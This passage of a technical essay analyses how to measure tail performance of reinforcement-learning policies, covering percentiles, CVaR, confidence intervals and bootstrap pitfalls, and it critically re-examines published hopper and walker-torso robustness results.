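| ε = 1 → ε = 0.1 | −161 | +420 | +1494 | +1295 | −175 | −221 | −208 |
| ε = 0.5 → ε = 0.1 | −59 | +634 | +1652 | +1254 | −144 | −145 | −171 |
| ε = 0.1 → ε = 0.05 | −174 | +44 | −215 | −382 | −347 | −370 | −313 |

Training with $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives higher returns than training on one hopper at every listed percentile, with by far the largest gains in the lower half. Most of that improvement could come simply from training on varied hoppers. The right baseline for measuring what the focus on bad episodes adds is $\varepsilon=1$. Compared with that baseline, returns are much higher in the lowest quarter and about 200 points lower in the upper half, and the difference crosses zero somewhere between P25 and P50.

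Lowering $\varepsilon$ further, from 0.1 to 0.05, raises P5 by 44 and lowers every other listed percentile, including P10 by 215. Whether the tail improved therefore depends on whether it is measured by P5 or P10, so the percentile should be chosen before the results are in. I wouldn't put much weight on the gain at P5 here, because it is tiny compared with the losses at the other percentiles.

The two percentiles disagree because they fall on different sides of the line between failed and completed episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues put that line at a return of roughly 2500 for the hopper. By this mark, both policies fail in between 5% and 10% of episodes. At P5, the comparison is therefore between two failed episodes, and at P10 it is between two completed ones, of which the one with $\varepsilon=0.05$ is slower. P10 jumps from $\varepsilon=0.5$ to 0.1 because it crosses the same line.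 With $\varepsilon=0.5$ the hopper fails in between 25% and 50% of episodes, so P10 is a failed episode, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is a completed one.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also computed P10 separately for each combination of torso mass and friction, where only the starting state varies. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, P10 was nearly equal to the mean. The remaining low returns in the pooled table therefore probably come far more from particular hoppers that the policy can't handle than from unlucky starts.

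### The means that don't fit

The means for $\varepsilon=0.3$ and 0.5 don't fit their percentiles, so the two rows are a poor example of what a mean can hide. The means are almost equal, at 3121 and 3122, but $\varepsilon=0.3$ is ahead by 1282 points at P25 (3251 against 1969) and by more than 400 at P5 and P10. From P50 to P90 it is behind by only 4 to 54 points, which is too little to cancel those gains. Joining the differences with straight lines gives $\varepsilon=0.3$ a mean about 300 points higher.

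The cap on the lower 90% of episodes points to the row for $\varepsilon=0.5$. Even if every episode up to P90 had the highest return its place in the table allows, those episodes would contribute only

$$0.05(984)+0.05(1196)+0.15(1969)+0.25(3430)+0.25(3481)+0.15(3567)\approx 2667$$

to the mean. To reach 3122, the top tenth would have to average about 4550, even though P90 is 3567 and P75 is less than 100 points below that. The row for $\varepsilon=1$ would need a top tenth averaging about 5120, and the row for $\varepsilon=0.75$ about 4340. The rows from 0.1 to 0.4 pass the check, and the row for 0.05 only just does. Either some of the printed numbers are wrong, or the means and percentiles come from different sets of episodes.

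The small decrease in average return that Rajeswaran and colleagues reported comes from the mean column, which falls by 161 from $\varepsilon=1$ to $\varepsilon=0.1$. The percentile columns imply that the average rises by roughly 300. If the percentile columns are right, $\varepsilon=0.1$ lost some speed in its good episodes but had a higher average return, and it may even have second-order dominance over $\varepsilon=1$. If the mean column is right, dominance fails at $\alpha=1$. The large gains at P10 and P25 depend only on the percentile columns, but we can't tell from the table whether they came with a lower average return.

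### When episodes trade places

A gain of 1494 at P10 means that the 10th-percentile return is 1494 higher under the new method. The episodes that were worst under the old method may have improved by a different amount, because the two lists of returns are no longer matched by episode after sorting, and the worst tenth under the new method may consist of entirely different episodes.

Suppose a baseline falls with a heavy torso, returning 300, and completes the walk on a slippery floor, returning 3000. A new policy does the reverse. Both have the same two returns, so every percentile difference is zero, even though one episode gained 2700 and the other lost 2700. If both of the new policy's returns were 100 higher, every percentile would be 100 higher too. The new policy would then have first-order dominance over the baseline, but it would still fall on the slippery floor where the baseline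 didn't. Rousselet calls a difference in the same direction at every decile "the hallmark of a completely effective method", which is too strong if it means that every episode improved.

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) states that the two readings agree when outcomes have the same ranking under both treatments, so that the worst episode under the baseline is also the worst under the new method, and so on up the list. Otherwise, percentile differences tend to understate how much individual episodes changed. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) states the general result that the average squared percentile difference is never larger than the average squared individual change. In the example with the exact swap, the first average is zero and the second is 2700².

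Some conclusions about individuals are still possible. *What Mean Impacts Miss* (2006), by Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, compares women in Connecticut randomly assigned to old or new welfare rules. In the later part of the experiment, after a time limit on benefits took effect, the new rules raised mean income by just $14 per quarter. The percentile differences were zero for the lowest 18 percentiles and negative for the next 24, by as much as $300. Bitler and colleagues point out that a negative difference at any percentile means some women must have lost income, though they can't tell which. But an episode can also get much worse with no negative difference at any percentile, as the invented walker shows.

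Medical and social experiments usually cannot measure individual effects, because each person receives only one of the two treatments. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, develop the best possible bounds on individual effects from such data and note that the average effect can be positive even when most people are worse off. A simulator can run both policies from the same starting state, so a paired evaluation measures individual changes directly.

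Whether it matters which episodes go badly depends on the decision. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* argues that someone choosing a single treatment for everybody needs only the distribution of outcomes under each treatment. Likewise, if a fleet of robots will meet the same mix of conditions as in the test, which episodes go badly makes no difference to the fleet's overall returns. It does matter if the mix might change. A policy that falls on slippery floors could do much worse in a wet winter than one that falls under heavy loads, even if their percentiles in the test were identical.

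### Eight changed outcomes and no change in the success rate

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, counted how often a simulated household robot's outcomes changed in either direction between paired attempts. They compared one policy under two conditions, rather than two methods. The policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, attempted each episode once under normal conditions and again with one thing changed, such as the lighting or the camera angle. Both attempts started from the same state and used the same random seed for the policy, because without a shared seed the policy didn't repeat its own actions even when nothing else had changed.

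There were four tasks, such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet, with 20 pairs of attempts each. Wang and colleagues calculated the drop in the success rate as

$$\Delta SR=\frac{N_{S\to F}-N_{F\to S}}{N}$$

where $N_{S\to F}$ is the number of successes that became failures, $N_{F\to S}$ is the number of failures that became successes, and $N$ is 80.

| Change | Success both times | Success → failure | Failure → success | Failure both times | Drop in success rate |
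|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by up to 2° | 55 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Light reduced to 60% | 54 | 5 | 7 | 14 | −0.025 |
| Strongest blur | 0 | 59 | 0 | 21 | 0.738 |

With the camera turned slightly, the policy succeeded in 59 of 80 attempts, the same number as before, but eight outcomes had changed. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the new successes as evidence of better robustness. A small change in the image probably alters the robot's movements a little, which can turn a borderline success into a failure or the reverse. The eight changes show that the policy is sensitive to the camera angle, which can't be seen from the success rate alone.

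The failed attempts also differed in how far they got. A camera turned by up to 6° and the mildest blur each reduced the success rate by 0.188. Among the attempts that newly failed, 19% with the turned camera and 36% with the blur ended before the robot had completed the first stage of the task.

### Why the worst baseline episodes seem to improve

With paired data, averaging the new method's gains over the episodes where the baseline did worst overstates the benefit. A low return is partly due to difficult conditions and partly due to bad luck, which usually doesn't repeat.

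The invented policy from run 1 shows how large the effect can be. Its three worst returns averaged 300, and all three came from triple torso mass, where its ten episodes averaged 2030. If we ran the same policy at triple mass from three new starting states, we should expect an average of around 2030. That would look like a gain of 1730 although the policy hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

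The same thing happens at the top, as in Wang and colleagues' search for suitable tasks. They gave the policy ten attempts at each of 16 tasks under normal conditions, then gave the same policy ten more at every task where it had succeeded at least four times. On rinsing a sink, it succeeded in all of the first ten attempts but only four of the next ten. On washing lettuce, which had the second-best start, it went from eight successes to six. The two tasks that had barely qualified, with four successes each, went to six and three.

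Using the same seeds for both methods doesn't remove the problem. Even if the baseline would fall again from the same starting states, an equally good policy with a different gait would tend to fall from others, so it would look better in the episodes where the baseline fell and worse in the rest.

To avoid this, the experimenter uses the first baseline run only to choose the episodes. The experimenter then reruns the baseline in the same environment instances with new seeds, runs the new method with those same new seeds, and compares the two sets of returns. Suppose the new method averages 2330 in the three selected cases and the baseline's rerun averages 2030. The gain is 300, whereas comparing the new method with the original returns would have given a gain of 2030. Several reruns per instance are better than one, since the average of three episodes can easily be high or low by chance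 again.

Percentile differences don't have this bias, because they compare the baseline's worst tenth of episodes with the new method's own worst tenth, and both include episodes that went badly by chance.

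## Sampling error in the tail and the summaries that discard it

Percentile differences avoid regression to the mean, but chance still affects them, especially at the low percentiles. In a test of 30 episodes, P10 is the third-lowest return, so one more or one fewer fall can change it completely. A test of this size is realistic, since the study of the walker with a heavier torso has 30 seeds.

### An interval for P10

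The true P10 is the return that 10% of episodes would fall below if a policy ran for endlessly many episodes under the same conditions. Each new episode therefore has a 10% chance of falling below it. Among $n$ independent episodes, the number $S$ that do so follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ flips of a biased coin.

Nobody knows the true P10, but its place in the sorted list of returns depends only on $S$. If $S$ is at least $k$, the $k$-th lowest return lies below the true P10. If $S$ is smaller than $l$, the $l$-th lowest return lies above it. Therefore

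$$\Pr\left(R_{(k)}\le P_{10}\le R_{(l)}\right)=\sum_{s=k}^{l-1}\binom{n}{s}\,0.1^{s}\,0.9^{\,n-s}$$

With $n=30$, $k=1$ and $l=8$, the sum is 0.95, so a 95% confidence interval for P10 runs from the lowest return to the eighth-lowest, whatever the distribution of returns. Lehmann and Paromau (2025), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, use such intervals for the scores of repeatedly trained machine-learning models. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) notes that they remain valid when some values are tied.

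| Episodes | Sample P10 | Interval of about 95% | Same interval as a share of the sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3rd lowest | lowest to 8th lowest | 3% to 27% |
| 100 | 10th lowest | 4th to 16th lowest | 4% to 16% |
| 1000 | 100th lowest | 81st to 119th lowest | 8% to 12% |

The row for 100 episodes mirrors an interval for the 90th percentile in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*.

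When the interval for 30 episodes misses the true P10, it is usually too high, which makes the policy look better than it is. There is a 4.2% chance ($0.9^{30}$) that none of the 30 comes from the worst tenth, in which case even the lowest return is above the true P10. This accounts for most of the permitted 5% error. A 95% interval for P10 requires at least 29 episodes, and Lehmann and Paromau give minimums of 59 for P5 and 299 for P1. A test of ten episodes, like the invented ones earlier, has a 35% chance of including none from the worst tenth.

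Suppose a walker falls in four of 30 episodes, with returns between 200 and 500, and earns at least 2600 in the other 26. The sample P10 comes from a fall, but the eighth-lowest return comes from a completed walk. The interval covers the whole gap between falls and completed walks, so we can't tell from the test which of the two the true P10 represents.

For large samples, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that explains why such gaps matter:

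$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)\approx\frac{q(1-q)}{n\,f(\xi_q)^2}$$

Here $q$ is the percentile as a fraction, $\xi_q$ is its true value, and $f(\xi_q)$ is the density of returns at that value, meaning how concentrated they are around it. If returns followed a bell curve, the standard error of P10 would be 1.7 times that of the mean, and P10 would need about three times as many episodes for the same precision. The density is close to zero between the returns of episodes where the policy falls and those where it walks. A policy that falls in about 10% of episodes has its P10 at that gap, where the error is far larger.

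All of this assumes independent episodes. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) test robots that learned from human demonstrations, and they warn against stopping once enough trials have gone well or running trials while the daylight changes. In simulation, the more likely problem is reusing environment instances. If an experimenter draws ten hoppers at random and runs each for 100 episodes, the test contains only ten draws of mass and friction. An interval that treats the 1000 episodes as independent would be much too narrow for a claim about hoppers in general. A fixed grid doesn't cause this problem if the claim is only about that grid, in which case the interval is, if anything, slightly too wide.

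### When no episode fails

If a policy falls with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ independent episodes without a fall with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty episodes without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to 9.5%, and 1000 such episodes with a rate of up to 0.3%.

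The same calculation gives the number of episodes needed to observe at least one from the worst 1%. The chance that $n$ episodes include one is $1-0.99^n$, which first reaches 95% at $n=299$. Even then, the experimenter may have only one such episode, which is little evidence of how bad the others are.

When some episodes fail, the binomial distribution gives a similar limit. Vincent and colleagues tested a robot that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, after adding objects to the table that were absent in training. With no other red object in view, it succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts (76%), and the 95% lower limit on its success rate was 64%. As they point out, this would satisfy a user who requires 60%, but not one who requires 70%, even though the observed rate was higher.

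### An interval for a percentile difference

The positions in one sorted list don't carry over to a difference between two lists, as Schultzberg and Ankargren (2022), in *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles*, explain. They work on experiments at the music service Spotify, where a change might be meant to help the users with the most buffering, and they use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the observed one. For two policies tested on the same seeds, it works like this:

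1. Draw $n$ episodes at random from the $n$ in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. With a fixed grid, draw separately within each environment instance.
2. For every drawn episode, take the returns of both methods.
3. Compute P10 for each method from these returns and subtract.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

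Schultzberg and Ankargren draw the two groups separately because each of their users sees only one version of the product. Doing the same with paired episodes would lose the benefit of the shared seeds. Taking the P10 of the paired differences in return would also be a mistake, because it measures how individual episodes changed rather than how the P10 changed.

The bootstrap works badly near the ends of the list because it can only reuse returns that have already occurred. With 100 episodes, P1 is the lowest return. About 63% of the new samples contain that episode and give the same P1, the rest give a higher one, and none gives a lower one. If the policy has a rare kind of fall that didn't occur in the test, resampling can't produce it. Lehmann and Paromau call the standard bootstrap problematic for every percentile except the median. They use a version that extends the list below its lowest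 value, by a distance that depends on the gap between the two lowest returns. That might work for a smooth tail, but if the two lowest returns are completed walks at 2600 and 2650, it is unlikely to predict a fall at 300.

A cruder approach, which needs no resampling, starts with a 97.5% order-statistic interval for each policy's P10. The lower limit for the difference is the new method's lower limit minus the baseline's upper limit, and the upper limit is the new method's upper limit minus the baseline's lower limit. The resulting interval covers the true difference at least 95% of the time, whether or not the episodes are paired. It is wider than necessary, but if it lies entirely above zero, the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Vincent and colleagues compare two robots' success rates in a similar way, with a separate 97.5% limit for each.

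### What CVaR takes from the tail

With 1000 episodes, P10 is the 100th-lowest return, while CVaR for the worst 10% averages the lowest 100. CVaR changes more gradually when every episode is either a fall or a completed walk. Suppose each fall earns 300 and each completed walk earns 3000. In a test of 30 episodes with three falls, both P10 and CVaR are 300. With two falls, P10 jumps to 3000, while CVaR rises to 1200. With one fall, CVaR is 2100. With more than three falls, both measures stay at 300.

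CVaR uses more of the tail but is still imprecise. With 30 episodes, it is the average of the worst three returns, so a single disastrous episode can change it a lot. Bootstrapping again can't account for disasters that didn't occur in the sample, so a strict lower limit requires an assumption about the worst possible return. Such an assumption is often reasonable for locomotion rewards, because a robot that falls immediately just earns very little.

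Some papers number CVaR levels from the other end, which can cause errors. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020), $\alpha=0$ means the ordinary average, so the worst 10% corresponds to $\alpha=0.9$. That paper's formula can also give a wrong value, because it rounds down the number of returns it adds up but not the number it divides by. With 25 episodes, the worst 10% is 2.5 episodes. If the lowest returns are 300, 400 and 500, the formula adds the first two and divides by 2.5, which gives 280, lower than any of the returns. Including half of the third return gives 380.

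### Testing several percentiles at once

Suppose two methods are equally good and an experimenter tests nine percentile differences, from P10 to P90, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 37%. Neighbouring percentiles come from the same sorted list and tend to rise and fall together, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%. Testing all nine in each of 24 shifted conditions gives 216 comparisons and about eleven false alarms on average.

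The easiest remedy is to choose one percentile to test in advance and treat the others as descriptive. Another is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which requires more data. With nine tests, the smallest sample that allows an interval for P10 grows from 29 episodes to 50.

Vincent and colleagues instead put a limit on the entire distribution, which covers every percentile simultaneously. If $F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled returns no higher than $x$, then with 95% confidence the true share is at most

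$$F_n(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{-\ln 0.05}{2n}}$$

for every $x$. This is the simple version of the bound, and theirs is slightly tighter. With 1000 episodes, $\varepsilon$ is 3.9 percentage points. The true P10 is then no lower than the 62nd-lowest return, whereas a limit for P10 alone would be the 85th-lowest. With fewer than 150 episodes $\varepsilon$ exceeds 10 points, and the bound puts no floor under P10 at all.

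They checked their version on five simulated tasks with altered colours for objects or surroundings. For each task they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 episodes, and between 91 and 97 of the bounds held. The raw distributions from the same episodes were too optimistic about half the time.

### More episodes or more training runs

So far the intervals have described one trained policy. A claim about a training method also has to allow for the differences between runs, which further episodes don't reduce. Suppose each of $m$ runs is tested for $n$ episodes and the report gives the average of their P10s. Its variance is roughly

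$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{m}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread of the true P10 between runs and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ is the sampling error of one run's P10. Only the second shrinks as $n$ grows.

If the true P10 has a standard deviation of 500 between runs, and estimating it from 100 episodes adds a sampling error of 300, the mean P10 of five runs has a standard error of 261. Testing each run for 10,000 episodes instead of 100 lowers that only to 224, while training 20 runs and testing each for 100 episodes lowers it to 130.

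A bootstrap for this average has to draw whole runs first and then episodes within each drawn run, so with five runs it has very little to draw from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that most published comparisons ignore the uncertainty from a limited number of training runs. That uncertainty is especially large for a low percentile over runs. Even with 100 runs, a 95% interval for P5 extends from the second-lowest run to the eleventh-lowest.

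### Summaries that leave out the worst results

Researchers often avoid these difficulties by reporting summaries less sensitive to extreme values. The table shows several common ones for 100 invented episodes, in which a fall earns 300 and a completed walk earns 3000.

| Falls in 100 episodes | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation (rounded) | Interquartile mean | Median absolute deviation | P95 minus P5 | P10 | CVaR, worst 10% |
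|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2190 | 950 | 2730 | 0 | 2700 | 300 | 300 |
| 15 | 2595 | 1630 | 3000 | 0 | 2700 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 2892 | 2360 | 3000 | 0 | 0 | 3000 | 1920 |

A band of one standard deviation around the mean doesn't reach the falls in any row. When returns form two tight groups, the band reaches the lower group only if that group contains at least half the episodes. Tanaka and Mahmood found a real case among training runs when they trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks and scored each run by its average return over all of training. On pendulum swing-up, where a motor has to swing a hanging pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed and scored near zero, outside the band. A study with five runs of this task would have a 17% chance of including no failures. Standard errors and confidence intervals for the mean are narrower than this band, because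 they measure uncertainty about the average and shrink as runs are added.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for comparing algorithms over many tasks with a handful of runs each, where one extreme score could otherwise decide the ranking. But up to a quarter of the results can be failures without affecting it, and in the row with 30 falls, only five enter the average. The interquartile range also leaves out the tails, so *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) supplements it with CVaR over repeated episodes of each trained policy.

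The paper by Agarwal and colleagues also proposes two measures that retain information about the tail. One is the average of the lowest quarter of scores, which is CVaR for the worst 25%. The other is the performance profile, a curve showing the share of runs that score above each value. If the scores are the episode returns of a single policy, the curve gives every return percentile and the share of episodes below any fixed return. Tanaka and Mahmood object that studying single tasks this way requires a separate curve for each algorithm on each task, more than a hundred in their case. Their objection is fair for a large benchmark but doesn't apply to a comparison of two walkers.

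They prefer the distance from P5 to P95, divided by the range of possible or observed scores so that tasks are comparable. This would have revealed the failed pendulum runs, but it measures spread, and a method that always fails can also have a small spread. For this reason they left out of one comparison the 27 of 48 tasks where at least one algorithm did badly even in its good runs. In another comparison, on five Atari games, the algorithms DQN and Rainbow had similar spreads, at 17% and 14% of the range. Yet Rainbow's P5 averaged 49% and DQN's 11%, so P5 itself is the number to look at for the bad runs.

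Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, measured how much returns vary between episodes of one fixed policy, which is closer to the question of bad episodes. They ran each trained policy 256 times with the same kind of noise as in training, and kept this spread separate from the differences between ten training seeds. Their measure is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their median. For a simulated four-legged robot with noisy actions, it was 119 for SAC and 0.9 for evolution strategies, which learn by trying random changes to the policy's parameters. SAC had the higher mean return, 6752 against 4349. On the half-cheetah the pattern was less clear, and TD3 had a smaller spread than evolution strategies under four of the five kinds of noise.

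The median absolute deviation is a poor guide to rare failures. Flageat and colleagues motivate their work with two imaginary robots that have the same mean score. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, while the other cooks a decent breakfast every day. If the superb breakfasts all score about the same, the first robot's median absolute deviation is close to zero, because more than half of its results are near the median. Flageat and colleagues chose the measure because outliers have little effect on it when there are few episodes, but in this example the burnt eggs are the outliers.

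To rank policies, Flageat and colleagues subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean, and the user chooses the multiple according to how much consistency matters. If both cooks have a spread of zero, no multiple would rank the consistent cook higher. The standard deviation would differ between the two cooks, and Flageat and colleagues report similar trends in their experiments when they use it instead. A large multiple can also produce a score that no longer resembles a return the robot could earn. At 2000, one of their settings for the four-legged robot, SAC's score with noisy actions drops from 6752 to −231,613.

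## Checking a published claim: the simulated walker with a heavier torso

Zhao's study of the walker with a heavier torso is one of the few to report return percentiles as well as means. When the torso had five times its normal mass, the low percentiles rose most. Zhao concluded that the method "primarily improves worst-case episodes rather than already-successful ones" and linked this pattern to safety-critical deployment. The percentiles partly support the conclusion about the worst episodes, but the walker still fails to walk even in the episodes that improved.

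### A frozen controller with a correction that switches on

The controller chooses its actions from camera images. Zhao trains it at normal torso mass and then freezes it. A second frozen network turns the images into lists of numbers, which tend to differ between conditions. When the numbers resemble those seen with a heavy torso, the program switches on a small extra network, which Zhao calls an expert, to correct the controller's actions. There is one expert for triple the normal mass and one for five times the mass. Under normal conditions the correction should stay off to protect the original skill. *Structured Action-Effect Observables for Residual RL under Hidden Actuator Drift* (Babu, 2026), a student project, uses a similar frozen controller with a learned correction for motors whose response changes.

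Each expert learns from comparisons between pairs of recorded behaviour. Zhao's first version produced no reliable gains and made the walker perform significantly worse in one test. HarderPairs, a version with the same architecture but more informative pairs, produced the published gains.

Detecting a change was easy. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal data by mistake, the detector flagged more than 95% of the data from every shift tested, including torso masses of four, six and eight times normal, which Zhao hadn't used to calibrate it. Telling one heavy torso from another was much harder, so the program sometimes switches on the wrong expert.

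Each expert trained on the torso mass it is tested with, so a better test of generalization is double the normal mass, which neither the controller nor the experts had trained on. At that mass, the mean return was 40.1 without the experts and 35.9 with them. The standard deviations were 16.0 and 17.6, so the difference could be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit from the experts.

### The gains at three and five times the mass

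Zhao ran the baseline and HarderPairs on the same 30 evaluation seeds in each of two blocks. In the second block, Zhao repeated the shift to see whether the experts were still useful. All the policies come from one training seed.

| Torso mass and block | Mean gain | 95% interval | Gain in interquartile mean | P10 gain | Seeds where HarderPairs did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times, first | +5.25 | 2.12 to 8.61 | +4.35 | +3.9 | 20 of 30 |
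| 3 times, second | +6.91 | 3.62 to 9.87 | +7.55 | +5.8 | 25 of 30 |
| 5 times, first | +5.95 | 2.81 to 9.14 | +5.83 | +11.3 | 21 of 30 |
| 5 times, second | +8.08 | 4.65 to 11.36 | +9.33 | +13.2 | 24 of 30 |

All four mean gains are statistically significant. The last column gives Zhao's reported probabilities of improvement as counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* uses a measure of the same name to compare algorithms over several training runs, ten per game in some of its benchmarks. Zhao's version compares episodes from a single training seed, so it doesn't measure how often retraining would produce a better policy.

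The gains look larger in the second block mostly because the baseline's mean fell, by 1.41 points at triple mass and 1.32 at five times the mass, although nobody had changed the baseline. HarderPairs rose by 0.24 and 0.81. None of these changes is significant, and Zhao interprets the second block as evidence that the correction lasts, not that it improves with use.

### Whether the worst episodes gained most

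At five times the mass, the P10 gain is well above the mean gain in both blocks, and the P25 gain in the second block is similar, at +14.1. But at three times the mass, P10 rose by 3.9 and 5.8, less than the mean in both blocks, while P50 rose by 4.2 and 8.6.

The interquartile mean makes it possible to estimate what happened at the top. It averages the middle half of the returns, so the overall mean gain is a quarter of the gain in the lowest quarter, plus half the gain in the middle, plus a quarter of the gain in the highest quarter. Rearranging gives

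$$\Delta_{\text{top}}=4\,\Delta_{\text{mean}}-2\,\Delta_{\text{middle}}-\Delta_{\text{bottom}}$$

If the P10 gain stands in for the gain in the lowest quarter, the highest quarter gained about 8 and 7 points in the two blocks at triple mass, but no more than 1 point in either block at five times the mass. So the good episodes gained at least as much as the bad ones at triple mass, and almost nothing at five times the mass. (This assumes that Zhao subtracted one policy's interquartile mean from the other's. If Zhao instead averaged the middle half of the seed-by-seed differences, the formula doesn't apply.)

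Zhao gives no confidence intervals for the percentile gains. With 30 episodes, an interval for P10 runs from the lowest return to the eighth-lowest, which would be too wide to be useful if some of those episodes were falls and others completed walks. Here the returns are close together, with a baseline standard deviation of about 6 points. If their distribution is roughly normal and HarderPairs has a similar spread, the standard error of a P10 gain is about 2.6 points, ignoring any benefit from pairing, so gains of 11.3 and 13.2 are unlikely to be luck. It is less certain that P10 gained more than the mean, since its gain was only about 5 points larger.

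These percentiles also don't track individual episodes. At five times the mass, HarderPairs failed to beat the baseline on nine of the 30 seeds in the first block and on six in the second.

### What a return of 27 means

The baseline's mean return is 26.4 at triple mass and 26.8 at five times the mass. To see what that means, we need the reward formula for this task, walker-walk from the DeepMind Control Suite. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives it as

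$$r=\frac{3h+u}{4}\cdot\frac{5v+1}{6}$$

Here $h$ is 1 when the torso is at least 1.2 metres high and close to 0 when it is on the floor. The uprightness score $u$ is 1 for a vertical torso, 0.5 for a horizontal one and 0 for an upside-down one. The speed score $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second, limited to the range 0 to 1. An episode has 1000 steps of 0.025 seconds each, so the highest possible return is 1000.

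| What the walker does for the whole episode | Return |
|---|---|
| Walks upright at 1 metre per second or faster | 1000 |
| Stands upright without moving | 167 |
| Lies flat and slides forward at 1 metre per second | 125 |
| Lies flat without moving | 21 |

The baseline therefore earns only about 6 points more than a walker that lies on the floor for 25 seconds. HarderPairs raises the average return at five times the torso mass to about 33 in the first block and 34 in the second. The baseline earns 935 with reduced friction and 976 with doubled joint damping, so the larger of the two mean gains closes less than 1% of the gap between the heavy-torso return and those scores.

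The mean return could rise by 8 points because the walker stands still for another 1.4 seconds before falling, or because it slides along the floor 8 centimetres per second faster after falling. Only the first looks like progress towards walking, but the return doesn't show which one happened.

Zhao's contrast between worst-case and already-successful episodes doesn't apply to these conditions, because the baseline had no successful episodes. With 30 returns, a mean of 26.8 and a standard deviation of about 6, no return could have been much above 60, which is far below the 167 points for standing upright throughout.

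The meaning of a P10 gain depends on where P10 starts. In the hopper experiments by Rajeswaran and colleagues, training on the worst episodes moved P10 from a failed episode to a completed one. For Zhao's walker, a gain of 13.2 leaves P10 at roughly 40 at most. The proportional increase may be large, but it doesn't help a user who needs the robot to walk. Reports of a percentile gain should therefore include the percentile's value and the return that counts as success.

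### The shift with a wide spread of returns

Zhao deliberately chose shifts that make the baseline fail badly and consistently. Several changes to friction and damping, and milder increases in gravity, did too little harm to be useful. This choice makes sense for training, since an expert can learn more easily from similar failures. But it leaves out conditions where some episodes go well and others badly, which is where improving the tail matters most.

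The closest test to such a condition reduced the motors' gear ratio to 0.3 of normal. The baseline averaged 65.2, with a standard deviation of 84% of the mean. An expert trained for this shift lowered the mean by 17.05 points ($p=0.07$), or about a quarter. The loss isn't significant at the 5% level, but it is larger than any of the mean gains with a heavy torso. Zhao suggests that the comparisons used for training mostly reflected random differences between episodes. There is no percentile table for this shift, so we don't know whether the loss came from the worst episodes or the better ones.

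Zhao says that episodes with the weaker gearing range from total failure, at around 15, to nearly normal performance, at around 90. But a return of 90 can't be nearly normal, because under the reward formula a walker that stands still earns 167. The stated range also conflicts with the stated spread. Returns between 15 and 90 with a mean of 65 can have a standard deviation of at most about 35, but the stated standard deviation is 84% of the 65.2 mean, or about 55.

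In a separate test, Zhao applied the torso-mass experts to the weaker gearing. The mean return barely changed, from 62.5 to 62.2, but the standard deviation rose from 34.1 to 45.8. Zhao calls the result a safe fallback with near-zero harm, though some episodes may have become considerably worse while others improved. The return percentiles would show whether this happened.

### Normal conditions and a second robot

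At normal torso mass, HarderPairs changed the mean by +4.68 in the first block (95% interval −1.77 to +11.18) and by −3.64 in the second (−10.43 to +2.28). Neither change is statistically significant, and the intervals make a loss of much more than 10 points (about 1% of a normal return) unlikely. This is good evidence that the method preserves average performance.

The evidence about rare falls is weaker. An early fall in one of a block's 30 episodes would have lowered the block's mean by about 30 points, so HarderPairs probably caused none in either block. But 60 episodes without an extra fall are still compatible with extra falls in about 5% of episodes. The detector's false alarms could plausibly cause such falls, since each alarm can switch on a correction that the walker doesn't need.

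The size of the losses also matters when judging the alternatives. Fine-tuning the whole controller lowered the return at normal mass by 20.1 points in the first block and 49.7 in the second, which Zhao describes as catastrophic forgetting. If the normal return is around 950, those losses are about 2% and 5%. Applying a single correction everywhere did cause a collapse, lowering the return by 409.9 points.

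Zhao also tested the method on cheetah-run, in which a flat, two-legged robot has to run fast. At five times the torso mass, the mean rose by 10.81 in the first block (interval 6.97 to 14.52) and 5.34 in the second (1.71 to 9.14). At triple mass the gains were 2.35 and 1.05, and both intervals include zero. The changes at normal mass were +3.66 (−9.77 to +20.04) and +5.98 (−1.99 to +14.17). The program chooses an expert by comparing the second network's numbers with the average for each condition. On this robot it used only the expert for five times the mass, because the averages for triple and normal mass were too close together.

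The cheetah results support the claim that the correction can raise the mean on more than one robot. They don't show how it affects the worst episodes, because Zhao reports no percentiles for the cheetah. Zhao also labels the p-values two-sided, but they match a one-sided test. For the first block at triple mass, the interval implies a two-sided value of about 0.18, not the reported 0.09. The gains at five times the mass are significant under either test.

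### What survives, and what would test the rest

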